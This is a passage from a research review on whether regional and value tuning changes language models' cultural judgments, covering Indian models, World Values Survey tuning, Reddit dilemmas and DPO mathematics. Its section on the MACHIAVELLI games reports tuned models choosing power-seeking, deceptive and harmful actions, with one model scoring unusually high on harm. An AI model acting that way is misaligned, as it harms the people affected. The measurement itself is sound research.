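NormAd consists of short stories about etiquette, and the model has to say whether the behavior in each one was acceptable. In one story, Emily is at a friend's house in India and passes the salt with only her left hand. Mistral 3.1 correctly answered no, whereas Sarvam-M answered yes. On the 29 Indian stories, Sarvam-M was right 35 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for its base model and 33 percent for guessing. Aryabhatta also did worse than its base model. The two models built on Llama 2 scored near chance, as did Llama 2.

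The stories come in three versions. The first names only the country, the second adds a relevant value such as hygiene in dining, and the third states the rule. Sarvam-M trailed Mistral 3.1 even on the version that states the rule (64 against 78 percent). A model needs no knowledge of India to answer that version, so part of the loss must come from applying a given rule to a case less well. Local knowledge may account for some of the rest, because Sarvam-M did slightly better than its base on American stories that named only the country (60 against 56 percent).

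Regional training could also change the office assistant's decisions about the father's e-mail without changing its priorities, by weakening its ability to apply a stated rule.

### Writing suggestions for Indian users

The team also recruited 115 Indian participants for a writing task. Each wrote short pieces about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, as well as an e-mail asking a boss for leave. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M with a prompt stating that the user was Indian.

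For foods and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were non-Indian, such as pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose Independence Day as a favourite festival, it suggested a barbecue, which is how many Americans celebrate theirs. Once the prompt mentioned an Indian user, all of its first suggestions were Indian, so it could produce Indian references but did not do so by default. Its descriptions remained generic, for example calling festivals "vibrant and joyful".

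The researchers measured how closely the assisted essays resembled those participants wrote unaided. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M, and 0.578 with Sarvam-M plus the added prompt. Sarvam-M's advantage is small, and the experiment doesn't show that regional training caused it, because GPT-4o is not Sarvam-M's base model. The task concerned style and cultural references, not conflicts between values. Even so, the results suggest that the gaps found in the benchmarks are also visible to people in ordinary use.

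### Tuning for a language and tuning for values

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of culturally grounded data, above all in pretraining. They argue that Western internet users wrote most of the pretraining text, and that a small amount of regional training cannot offset it. According to the technical reports they cite, the developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages and had little original Hindi text to add. One source of original text was a set of about 6,000 how-to articles.

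This hypothesis is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Testing it would require training the same model on different amounts of Indian text, or adding the text at different stages. Krutrim-2 also complicates the hypothesis. The researchers believe an Indian company pretrained it from scratch, yet its answers lean clearly towards American opinion, so Indian ownership of the whole process was not enough to align it with Indian opinion. The hypothesis could still hold if most of Krutrim-2's pretraining text came from the same Western-dominated web.

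Another, simpler explanation is that most of these developers were not trying to change the models' values. Developers use *language tuning* to make a model understand and write a language. The target answers may be translations of what an English-speaking assistant would say. If an English example advises a 24-year-old to follow her own wishes about a job abroad, supervised fine-tuning on a Hindi translation makes the same advice more likely in Hindi. In *value tuning*, developers choose target answers because they reflect how local people rank values, and this can be done in any language.

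*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites an experiment by Jinnai in which the moral norms reflected in the training data mattered more than the data's language. A model trained on English data that reflected Japanese moral norms outperformed one trained on Japanese data that reflected Western norms.

Developers had mostly trained the Indic models on something other than survey questions, so those questions were not strictly familiar items. The Indian results show that language tuning does not reliably bring local opinions with it, but they do not show that deliberate value tuning fails. Without a clear change on familiar items, they are not evidence of fallback either.

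India may not be unusual in this respect. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, the regional models that fell short of local values came from Japan (LLM-jp and Swallow), South Korea (EXAONE and A.X) and Singapore (SEA-LION). However, the results are pooled and do not compare each model with its base model, so they don't show how much difference regional training made.

### Training on survey answers

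Czolgowski and Iyasele attempted value tuning in a study dated September 2026. They started with three instruction-trained models: Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), the Polish model Bielik (11 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 billion). They tested the models on a single World Values Survey question, "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 to 10. The average answer is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. The study used Slovakia in place of Poland, which was missing from that wave of the survey.

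The researchers gave each model descriptions of 63 demographic groups, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, and collected 100 answers for each group. They measured how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match those of real respondents, as a share of the largest possible move. A score of 0 is a perfect match.

No model was closest to its own country or the stand-in for it. Qwen did worst of all on Chinese groups, with an average of 0.436. About half of Chinese respondents choose 1, but Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 on their behalf.

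The researchers tuned each model on the five groups where it did worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. The training data paired other WVS questions, excluding any about religion, with each group's most common answer. This gave 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen. Training with LoRA took less than 15 minutes per model.

Bielik improved on all five American groups, and its average distance fell about 17 percent, from 0.342 to 0.284. Qwen got worse on four of its five Chinese groups, and its average distance rose from 0.578 to 0.659. With only five groups, that increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

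The researchers read Bielik's improvement as a sign that it had learned how these Americans answer surveys in general, but its results for other countries make that doubtful. The distance between its answers and those of Chinese groups left out of the training rose by 50 percent on average, while the distance for Slovak groups fell by 10 percent. The tuning had apparently pushed its answers up the scale for nearly everyone, which helped where people are religious and hurt where they are not. Qwen's answers for its Chinese targets also moved up, even though it had been trained on Chinese answers. A habit picked up from the answer scales of the other questions could explain both results. The researchers suggest that some difference between the models could also explain them, since Qwen is smaller and may have had stronger prior training towards inoffensive answers. The study had no matched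 control to help decide between these explanations.

Only the Qwen half of the experiment tried to bring a model closer to its country of origin, and it failed. The Bielik half succeeded, but it made a Polish model better at imitating Americans. In both cases the prompt named the country, so the study measured how well a model plays an assigned respondent, not what it favours by default. All the tests used the WVS.

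A larger experiment from the same month, reported in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), had a more encouraging result on held-out questions. Ziaei trained two models on 100,000 answers to 15 WVS questions from 12 countries, then tested them on six other WVS questions, again with a description of the respondent in each prompt.

The accuracy of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 38.4 to about 53 percent with either of two training methods. Always giving the most common answer to each question would score 52.6 percent, so Qwen only matched this crude rule, while Tulu did somewhat better.

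Along with these gains, the tuning made Tulu's answers less varied. Their spread fell from 64 percent of the spread among real respondents to 50 percent. For Nigeria it was only 11 percent, compared with 70 to 87 percent for the five Western countries. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also reports a trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity after training on WVS answers. A model tuned in this way may learn a country's majority view and treat it as everyone's, which would be a poor basis for advising a daughter and a father who disagree.

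One of Ziaei's held-out questions asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The tuned Tulu model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4o also answered "never" every time without any survey tuning, so the answer probably comes from general assistant training. Few developers would want to change this answer, but survey tuning can evidently leave a strong default in place even on a question from the same survey.

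Value tuning can change answers to survey questions that were not in the training data, including questions on other subjects. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), researchers trained a model on one survey topic at a time and tested it on the others. The match with people's answers improved for nearly every pair of topics. The topics overlap, however, since a question about religion may also concern politics or gender. When the researchers asked the tuned model open-ended questions, they saw no discernible difference from the base model. They had trained it only to choose the letter of an answer, and they judged the open-ended answers by reading them, so they could have missed a small change.

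## Does training on survey answers change moral judgments and choices in games?

Survey training sometimes improves a model's answers to other questions from the same survey. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also affects how a model judges a described conflict and what the model does when it has to act. The researchers trained three models to give one value a low rating, then had the models judge quarrels from Reddit and play text-based adventure games. The paper first appeared in August 2025 as *Survey-to-Behavior*, and the revised version has some new experiments and noticeably different results. Both versions study value tuning in general and use no released national model or country's survey data.

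### Lowering one value at a time

The researchers grouped 54 short goals, such as being creative, having no debts and honouring elders, under 20 values. Most of these values are subdivisions of Schwartz's ten. Conformity, for example, splits into obedience to rules and *interpersonal conformity*, which covers politeness and respect for elders. A language model wrote 594 first-person sentences, eleven per goal, that express the goals in everyday life. The researchers then used templates to turn these sentences into 16,000 prompts for a rating from 1 to 6.

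The researchers used three models that could already follow instructions: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and Falcon3 7B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Each model first rated the sentences without extra training. The researchers then used LoRA to train a separate copy of each model for each value. The target answer was 1 for sentences about the chosen value and the model's own earlier rating for all other sentences. They also trained a matched control on the model's own earlier ratings for every sentence.

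On familiar kinds of sentences that were not in the training data, the average rating of the chosen value fell by 2.03 points in Llama, 2.24 in Qwen3 and 1.87 in Falcon3. This is a clear change, enough to lower a rating of 5 to about 3.

### Quarrels on Reddit

The unfamiliar items came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA), where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took posts from an existing collection and had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose the value most central to each conflict. GPT-4o also predicted whether a reader who holds that value to a high standard would judge the poster "in the wrong", "not in the wrong" or "neutral", and did the same for a reader who holds it to a low standard. The researchers told GPT-4o to leave a post unlabeled if no single value dominated.

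A model that has learned to give a value a low rating should move towards the low-standard verdict. The researchers measured this movement with *probability gain*, which the revised paper defines as

probability gain = Δp(low) − Δp(high) + 0.5 × Δp(third).

Δp is the change in a verdict's probability after training. "Low" and "high" are the verdicts that GPT-4o predicted for the two readers, and "third" is the remaining verdict.

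An invented case shows how the measure works. A woman lends a friend money and insists on repayment once the agreed date passes, although he is short of cash. A reader who cares a lot about keeping promises would say she was not in the wrong, whereas one who cares little might say she was. Training lowers a model's probability for "not in the wrong" from 0.70 to 0.60, raises "in the wrong" from 0.20 to 0.30, and leaves "neutral" at 0.10. The probability gain is 0.10 − (−0.10) + 0, or 20 percent.

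Only ten points of probability have moved in this example, but the measure counts each of them twice, once for leaving the first verdict and once for reaching the opposite one. If the ten points had gone to "neutral", the gain would have been 15 percent. In both cases the most probable verdict is still that the woman is "not in the wrong".

In the original experiment, the average gain was 11.4 percent for Qwen3, 2.89 percent for Llama and 0.87 percent for Falcon3. If probability moved only from one verdict to its opposite, Qwen3's gain represents a shift of less than six percentage points and Falcon3's less than half a point. Unless the shift was concentrated in a few posts, it would change the most probable verdict only where two verdicts were already close in probability.

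The carry-over ratio requires both effects on the same scale, and any conversion is open to argument. A simple one is to express each effect as a share of the largest possible change. Qwen3's fall of 2.24 rating points is 45 percent of the distance from 6 to 1. Its gain of 11.4 percent is 5.7 percent of the distance from certainty in one verdict to certainty in the opposite one. The ratio is about 0.13 for Qwen3, 0.04 for Llama and 0.01 for Falcon3. These numbers may be too low, because a model that already favoured the low-standard verdict on many posts could not shift much further toward it on those posts. Still, only a very different conversion would bring any of the three ratios close to 1.

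The labels are a more serious weakness. GPT-4o labelled both the value at stake in each quarrel and the expected direction of change. The researchers had people check the labels for the revised paper and found them generally reasonable, but still describe them as subjective. They also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, white, male and liberal. A positive gain therefore shows that a model moved in the direction GPT-4o labelled as expected on the kinds of conflict such people post about, but not that it moved towards anyone's actual judgment.

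The first version also had a technical problem, because the researchers measured the probability of the verdict's first token instead of letting the models write an answer. *Look at the Text* (2024), which examined how instruction-trained models answer multiple-choice questions, strongly cautions against relying on this probability alone, because it may not match the answer the model goes on to write. The revised experiment scores the whole verdict, but it still restricts the model to three verdicts, so neither version tests the advice a user would get in conversation.

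### Dependability and politeness

The average hides large differences between values. Dependability, which covers responsibility and loyalty to friends, shifted clearly and consistently in all three models. In one of the posts under this label, a couple had borrowed an infant car seat from friends and stored it in their basement. The basement flooded, and repair workers threw the seat out because of mould. The poster felt guilty when the friends asked for it back. The training sentences for dependability were about things like keeping promises to friends and being there for them in times of need, so what a model learns by giving those sentences a 1 applies almost directly to this dilemma.

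Interpersonal conformity didn't carry over in any of the models, and the shifts tended to go the wrong way. Its training sentences were mostly about surface politeness, such as saying please and thank you, smiling at strangers and showing respect to elders. GPT-4o applied the label much more broadly, to posts about friendships, boundaries and keeping the peace. One of these posts describes two writers of superhero fan fiction who fell out over a shared character, and a lower rating for saying "please" and "thank you" gives little indication of which of them was at fault.

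Nie and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the test cases overlap with the training text. On this account, the tuning affected the dependability posts because they resemble the training sentences in content, though not in form. Such carry-over is fairly narrow. A developer who trained a model on sentences about visiting one's parents could expect some effect on stories about neglected parents, but much less on a father's request to see an employee's private message.

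The researchers formed this explanation by reading posts after seeing the results, and another explanation fits part of the pattern. The survey rating for interpersonal conformity had hardly fallen in Llama and Falcon3, so the original experiment properly tests this value only in Qwen3.

### Larger gains in the revised experiment

For the revised paper, the researchers returned to Schwartz's ten broad values and tested the tuned models on 2,902 labels from Reddit posts. Both effects grew, as the table shows. The ratings are average changes on sentences outside the training data.

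| | Rating, original | Gain, original | Rating, revised | Gain, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −2.24 | 11.4% | −2.57 | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.03 | 2.89% | −2.39 | 10.5% |
| Falcon3 7B | −1.87 | 0.87% | −2.26 | 5.0% |

The order of the models stayed the same, which is some evidence that the differences between them are real. The ratings of the other nine values moved by only 0.18 to 0.56 points on average, so the tuning didn't simply lower all of a model's ratings. Standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics also showed no sign of serious damage. But the two versions differ in both their values and their scoring method, so it is hard to say why the gains are so much larger in the second.

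Lowering security accounts for more than half of Qwen3's average gain of 18.3 percent. It produced a gain of 60.7 percent on 500 posts, and without those posts the average would be about 9.5 percent. Achievement had a gain of 39.6 percent, though on only 95 posts. A developer who saw only the average would overestimate the gain for most values and underestimate it for these two.

Self-direction, security, achievement, benevolence and universalism moved in the expected direction in every model, but conformity did not in any, with gains of −3.6 percent in Falcon3, −2.4 in Llama and −3.0 in Qwen3. Conformity's survey ratings had fallen this time, so weak tuning can't explain this result, as it might have the original one. However, when the researchers stopped giving half credit for movement to the third verdict, Falcon3's result became slightly positive (1.7 percent) and Qwen3's came close to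 zero. Tradition also showed no clear gain in Llama or Qwen3, but with only 31 posts there was little chance of detecting one.

If local people side with the father more often than the base model does, a developer would most want to adjust conformity and tradition, the opposites of self-direction in Schwartz's circle. The results leave one alternative, lowering self-direction, which did carry over, with gains of 12.5 percent in Falcon3, 25.6 in Llama and 8.7 in Qwen3. Training a model to care less about personal freedom might therefore change its judgment of the daughter's case more than training it to care about family duty. But it might also make the model dismissive of personal freedom in cases where local people value it highly.

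Raising a value worked less well than lowering it. The researchers trained further copies to give the chosen value a 6 instead of a 1, and the average shift in the intended direction was 3.6 percent in Llama, 2.1 in Qwen3 and 0.6 in Falcon3. They attribute this to a ceiling effect, since the models already rated most values fairly high before training. Conformity again barely moved. It shifted by less than one percent in all three models, and in Llama it shifted in the wrong direction.

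This matters for national models because a country's profile is a set of mostly moderate differences across many values, some upwards and some downwards. The Reddit experiments changed one value at a time and pushed it to the end of the scale. None of them trained a model on a whole country's ratings, in which family duty might rise by half a point while achievement stays the same. Smaller changes in training would presumably produce smaller changes in judgment, and changes to neighbouring values could reinforce or cancel each other. The models tested also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, comparable to several of the Indian models but far fewer than Jupiter-N's 120 billion. Since three models of nearly the same size gave such different results, there is little basis for predicting what a larger one would do.

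### The effect of wording

The revised paper offers a second explanation for conformity's failure, which the researchers tested, unlike the first. They noticed that sentences about conformity tend to describe restraint, such as following an organisation's rules, whereas sentences about other values tend to describe something a person does. They counted words of each kind and found that about 75 percent of the conformity sentences contained a word like "follow", "obey" or "respect", while 20 percent contained a word like "choose", "pursue" or "support". For self-direction and the other values that concern openness to change, the proportions were 17 and 54 percent.

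The researchers then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the conformity sentences to describe active behaviour while keeping the same value and general meaning, and they trained new copies of the models on the rewritten sentences. The gain rose from −3.6 to 3.6 percent in Falcon3, from −2.4 to 2.8 in Llama and from −3.0 to 2.0 in Qwen3. They also did the reverse for three values that had carried over, turning active sentences into statements that something "is important". The gains shrank in all three models. In Qwen3, for example, the gain for self-direction fell from 8.7 to 0.3 percent.

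This is the strongest causal evidence in the paper, because only the wording changed. It is also useful for developers, since standard survey items often take the static form that worked worse. The WVS item on adult children, for instance, states a duty without describing anyone carrying it out. However, conformity is largely restraint, so a sentence that describes it as active behaviour may no longer describe quite the same value. The gains after rewriting were also small.

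The largest effect in the rewriting experiment was in Qwen3, where the gain for universalism fell from 14.6 percent to −11.8 percent when the sentences became static. The value was supposedly the same and the target rating was still 1, but the model's judgments now moved away from the expected verdict. If the training had lowered universalism's general priority, a change of phrasing shouldn't have reversed the result. It seems more likely that the model learned a mixture of the value and the style of the sentences, and that the style also affected its judgments.

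In Llama and Qwen3, supervised fine-tuning produced far larger average gains than two other methods that used the same amount of data. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, produced average gains ranging from −3.5 to 1.2 percent.

### Choices in text-based games

To test actions as well as judgments, the researchers used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games that *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. In each scene, the player picks from a list of actions, and the choice determines the next scene. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes, with labels for the harm each action does.

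Three scores summarise a player's conduct, apart from its success in the game:

- *Power* adds up the player's gains in physical force, money, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being.
- *Violations* counts actions that break a moral rule, such as deception, theft or killing.
- *Disutility* counts the occasions on which the player's action leaves other characters worse off.

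A player that chooses at random scores 100 on each, and lower scores are better.

Nie and colleagues gave the models a summary of the game and a list of achievements, and told them to complete as many as possible and maximise their points. They also told the models to stay in character, reply only with the number of an action and never decline to act. The prompt did not mention ethics. The software sampled each reply, so the scores reflect choices the models actually made. The researchers ran each model through the games five times. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), the same action in the same scene always has the same outcome, so differences between the five runs came from sampling.

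In the original experiment, the researchers tuned each model towards four value profiles. Each profile is a set of ratings that they expected to have one effect: a higher game score, less power, fewer violations or less disutility. The table gives each model's baseline and tuned scores on the measure that each profile was expected to change.

| Profile | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
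| Maximise game score | 113.74 → 107.42 | 117.89 → 112.10 | 104.85 → 111.19 |
| Minimise power | 94.25 → 96.56 | 128.34 → 102.23 | 93.94 → 94.20 |
| Minimise violations | 88.50 → 91.71 | 97.30 → 92.96 | 86.52 → 85.86 |
| Minimise disutility | 96.42 → 93.91 | 193.52 → 141.25 | 94.67 → 98.30 |

Six of the twelve results moved in the intended direction, which is what chance alone would produce. Falcon3 barely changed on power or violations, its disutility rose slightly, and its higher game score was within the normal variation between runs. Llama's violations increased after training meant to reduce them.

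Qwen3's results look much better. The profile for minimising power lowered the model's power score from 128.34 to 102.23 and its disutility from 193.52 to 101.97, with no loss in game score. Taken alone, these figures would be strong evidence that survey training can affect a model's actions.

The improvements in power and disutility probably reflect a single change in behaviour, which makes them less impressive. The whole fall in power came from one of its four components, influence over other characters' well-being, which dropped from 184.78 to 103.60. The components for money, physical force and social influence all rose slightly. Disutility also measures effects on other characters' well-being, and it fell by a similar amount.

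Qwen3's baseline disutility score was also strangely high. Llama and Falcon3 started at about 95, as would most players that pay no particular attention to harm. On ten of the games, Mujtaba and colleagues recorded a score of 98 for an agent based on Meta's older Llama 2 and 177 for one they had trained only to win points. The choice of games differs, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but an untuned assistant would not be expected to do more harm than a player trained only to win. Qwen3's violation count was quite ordinary, at 97.30.

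One possible explanation is that Qwen3 kept repeating a harmful choice in a few games, and some of the training happened to stop this. The researchers report scores by type of harm, not by game, so their figures can't be used to test this explanation directly. The results for the profile for minimising disutility give it some support, because the profile's effect varied much more between runs for Qwen3 (a standard deviation of 27 points) than for Falcon3 (2 points).

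The profile for minimising violations was similar to the one for minimising power. It reduced Qwen3's violations a little, but left power at 127.70 and disutility at 189.72. This is another reason to doubt that a general concern for others carried over from the ratings to the games, since two similar profiles should then have had more similar effects. Small differences in the training data apparently determined whether Qwen3 kept its unusual behaviour.

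In the revised paper, the researchers replaced the four profiles with a simpler test. They lowered the rating for either achievement or power and compared the result with a control trained on the model's own ratings. Lowering the power rating left Qwen3's power score unchanged, raised Llama's by 5.45 points and reduced Falcon3's by 1.69. The original 26-point fall in Qwen3 did not reappear. Although the training was different, this suggests that the lower power rating did not cause that fall.

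Lowering achievement had more consistent effects. Game scores fell in all three models, by 7.30 points in Qwen3, 3.08 in Llama and 9.55 in Falcon3, and violations fell slightly as well. Nie and colleagues attribute this to a close match between training and test, because the survey sentences express approval of success and the models are prompted to seek achievements and points in the games. They attribute the results for power to a poor match, because the training sentences concerned legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, whereas the games mostly record what a player gains at each step and whom it harms.

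The achievement result is still modest. Game scores in the original experiment typically varied by 4 to 10 points between runs, and if the new runs varied as much, Llama's fall of about 3 points could easily be due to chance. The lower score could also mean that the model became slightly worse at the games rather than that it valued achievement less.

The games differ from office work in ways that could make carry-over look stronger or weaker. A player can't refuse to act or ask another character for permission, whereas the assistant could ask the daughter. A model told to stay in character may also choose as an adventurer would, regardless of its survey ratings. Tests in which a model uses software tools to handle messages and files more closely resemble the case of the father's e-mail.

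## Why would a tuned model return to its base model's defaults?

When a model's ratings changed a lot in the Reddit and game experiments, its judgments and choices usually changed much less. One explanation is that tuning adds a local preference to the model's existing tendencies, which still determine the outcome where that preference is weak. The mathematics of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common tuning method, shows how this can happen without any mechanism for resisting the new values.

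### The base model's odds

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. A local annotator might compare two replies to a daughter who wants to work abroad and prefer the one that asks her to think of her parents. A later section covers national preference adapters trained with DPO.

The method starts from a trade-off. The tuned model should earn a high reward r, a number for how well an answer fits the marked preferences, but it should also stay close to the model from which training began. In symbols, training maximises

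average reward − β × (divergence from the base model),

where the divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the penalty for moving away. If a model could take on any probabilities at all, the best solution would be

p_tuned(y|x) = p_base(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here p(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward (not LoRA's rank), and Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. DPO solves this equation for the reward, expressing it through the ratio of the two models' probabilities. A developer can then train directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

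Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's. For two answers A and B,

tuned odds of B against A = base odds of B against A × exp(m), with m = (r(B) − r(A))/β.

The margin m is how strongly the learned reward favours B. If the reward favours neither answer, m is zero, exp(m) is 1, and the tuned model falls back completely to the base model's odds.

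Suppose A sides with the daughter's freedom and B with the family, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Margin for B | Odds of B against A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 0.65 |

On a familiar question, training might produce a margin of 2, which raises B's probability to about 0.65 and reverses the decision. On the father's e-mail, which looks quite unlike the training pairs, the margin might be only 0.5, which raises B's probability to about 0.29. The priority has partly carried over, but an assistant that always takes the most probable option still sides with the daughter.

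A decision can also stay unchanged because the base model's default is too strong. If the base model gives A a probability of 0.98, the full margin of 2 raises B's probability only from 0.02 to 0.13, even though the tuning affects the unfamiliar case as much as the familiar ones. A tester can tell the two causes apart by estimating the margin m for each item, as the logarithm of the tuned model's odds minus the logarithm of the matched control's. A small margin suggests that the developer needs more varied training data, whereas a large margin with no change of decision suggests that the developer needs stronger training or has to accept the default.

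The "base" in this formula is whatever model DPO started from. If a developer runs supervised fine-tuning on local data before DPO, that base is already localised, and returning to its odds would not mean returning to the foreign company's defaults.

### How real training differs

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found a pattern close to the one in the example, though they studied value tuning in general and not a national model. They generated two answers to each of 9,453 prompts on topics such as immigration, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one copy of a small Llama 3 model to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. DPO strongly amplified a stance that the model already favoured after supervised fine-tuning, but when the training pairs favoured the opposite stance, the model moved only part of the way towards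 it.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a separate reward model and an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. It changed the average probability of a supportive stance on immigration by 0.02 at most. The stances could move further when Bhatia and colleagues weakened the penalty. Two widely used preference data sets that they also tried had little effect on the model's stances under any method. The better and worse answers in those sets differed mostly in style, tone or length and rarely in the position they took, so training on them could hardly teach the model to favor one value over another.

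The formula does not predict how large the margin will be on an unfamiliar case. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, any model can be described as a reward-tuned version of any other, with the reward calculated from the two models' probabilities. The formula therefore fits a model that fully keeps its tuned priorities just as well as one that has returned to its base model's defaults. Which of these happens depends on how the network extends the margins it learned in training. The same weights produce every answer, so the network can't set each answer's probability independently, and training on survey questions may leave the odds in the office case unchanged or shift them in either direction.

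There is some evidence that the rewards implicit in DPO generalize poorly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared them with rewards from a model that has a dedicated scoring layer, which can share the same data, loss function and starting model. The implicit rewards relied more on superficial cues in the wording and often did worse when the wording changed. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also reports that DPO's implicit reward consistently underperformed an explicitly trained one in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. If a model has learned to reward phrases such as "your duty to your parents", the priority may not carry over to tasks in an office mailbox, where such phrases may be rare.

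Developers usually build a separate reward model from a language model, and Christian and colleagues found that the reward model also keeps some of the language model's leanings. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference data and settings, and had them score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", higher, while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". They found the same difference in the raw pretrained models.

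In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, then stabilised about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to close most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, and Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. One-word answers differ greatly from office decisions, and general preference data may change a value less efficiently than data chosen to change it. Still, the contrast between freedom and family resembles the conflict in the father's case, and Jupiter-N had only about 1,400 examples of British norms. The base model's leanings can thus enter the formula twice, through p_base and through the reward.

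Supervised fine-tuning, which most of the projects described so far used, has no penalty for moving away from the base model. But it starts from the base model's weights, and a short run with little data may not change them much. LoRA restricts the change further. At rank 16, its correction to a layer depends on just 16 combinations of the thousands of numbers that enter the layer. If an e-mail produces values near zero for all 16, the layer processes it almost as it would in the base model. But training may also settle on combinations that are active for nearly every prompt, in which case the correction applies to e-mails as much as to surveys.

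In two 2024 studies, LoRA generally preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) tested these abilities after instruction training on programming, and models scored 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. After instruction training on mathematics, however, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found less forgetting with LoRA even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, though LoRA forgot more at high learning rates. A method that preserves abilities may plausibly preserve value defaults too, but neither study tested that.

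### What the model learns from its examples

A margin can also be small on unfamiliar cases because the model learned something other than the value. Suppose the replies that favour family duty in a developer's training pairs are also formal and respectful, while those that favour freedom are casual. The model could then fit every pair just as well by learning to prefer formal replies. In the office case, both options may be equally formal, so that preference wouldn't favour either one and the tuned model would follow the base model's default.

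*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two such explanations models adopt. It first pairs a value with a surface feature, then separates them. A model sees a series of choices in which a user always prefers, for example, an AI tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that is fair and uses informal language. The model then predicts whether the user would choose a harmless but informal tool or a fair but formal one. It picks the harmless tool if it has inferred the value and the formal tool if it has inferred the stylistic preference.

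The researchers combined eleven values, five from Schwartz's list, with 20 surface features that human raters had judged shallow. They set the choices in eight fields, including health care, finance and customer service. They gave each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta 5, 20 or 40 examples before a test question, and collected 104,725 usable answers.

The models followed the value in 30 percent of answers on average, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Every model scored below chance, so they had detected a pattern in the examples but mostly followed the surface feature. More examples didn't help (31 percent with 5 and 30 percent with 40), and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25 percent. Telling them outright to go by the underlying value raised the average to only 33 percent. Of the eleven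 values, the models followed tradition most often, at 51 percent, which is only about as often as they followed the surface feature.

These models were not fine-tuned for the task. They were given examples in the prompt and asked to predict another person's choice rather than make their own. The result therefore shows which explanation models tend to infer from examples, and fine-tuning may work differently. Ashkinaze and colleagues also describe the perfect link between value and surface feature as a worst case. Real training data would break that link at least some of the time. None of the nine models was newer than April 2025.

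It is also hard to call 30 percent a failure, because the examples support both explanations equally, so a model that goes by formality hasn't made a logical mistake. People asked to predict users' choices picked the expected option in 91 percent of 200 trials, but they had been told which value the user preferred. Nobody measured what people would infer from the ambiguous examples alone. Models were also highly accurate when told which values the options expressed, which suggests that the difficulty is in inferring the value from a pattern of choices, not in recognising it in an option.

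Fine-tuning can cause a similar confusion. In *Survey-to-Behavior*'s revised experiments, rewording the training sentences reversed the effect of lowering universalism in one model. A developer can reduce this risk by writing the better and worse replies in the same styles, so that only the value predicts which is better.

### Is tuning only superficial?

The *superficial alignment hypothesis*, proposed by Zhou and colleagues in 2023, holds more broadly that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users, in their words as quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Supporters point out that a few examples, changes to a few parameters or a well-written prompt can turn a base model into a usable assistant. The 2026 paper argues that terms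 such as "knowledge" and "formats" are too vague to settle what would count as evidence for or against the hypothesis.

Applied to local tuning, the hypothesis seems to predict that the model will return to its base model's defaults. A thousand survey answers would teach it to answer surveys the local way, and its handling of the father's e-mail would still come from pretraining. However, the pretraining text of a large model also contains much about how people in different countries think. GPT-5.4, for example, could predict national opinions that it didn't express by default. If a little tuning can select a local way of judging that the model has already learned, a change that is shallow in the network could still affect nearly everything the model writes.

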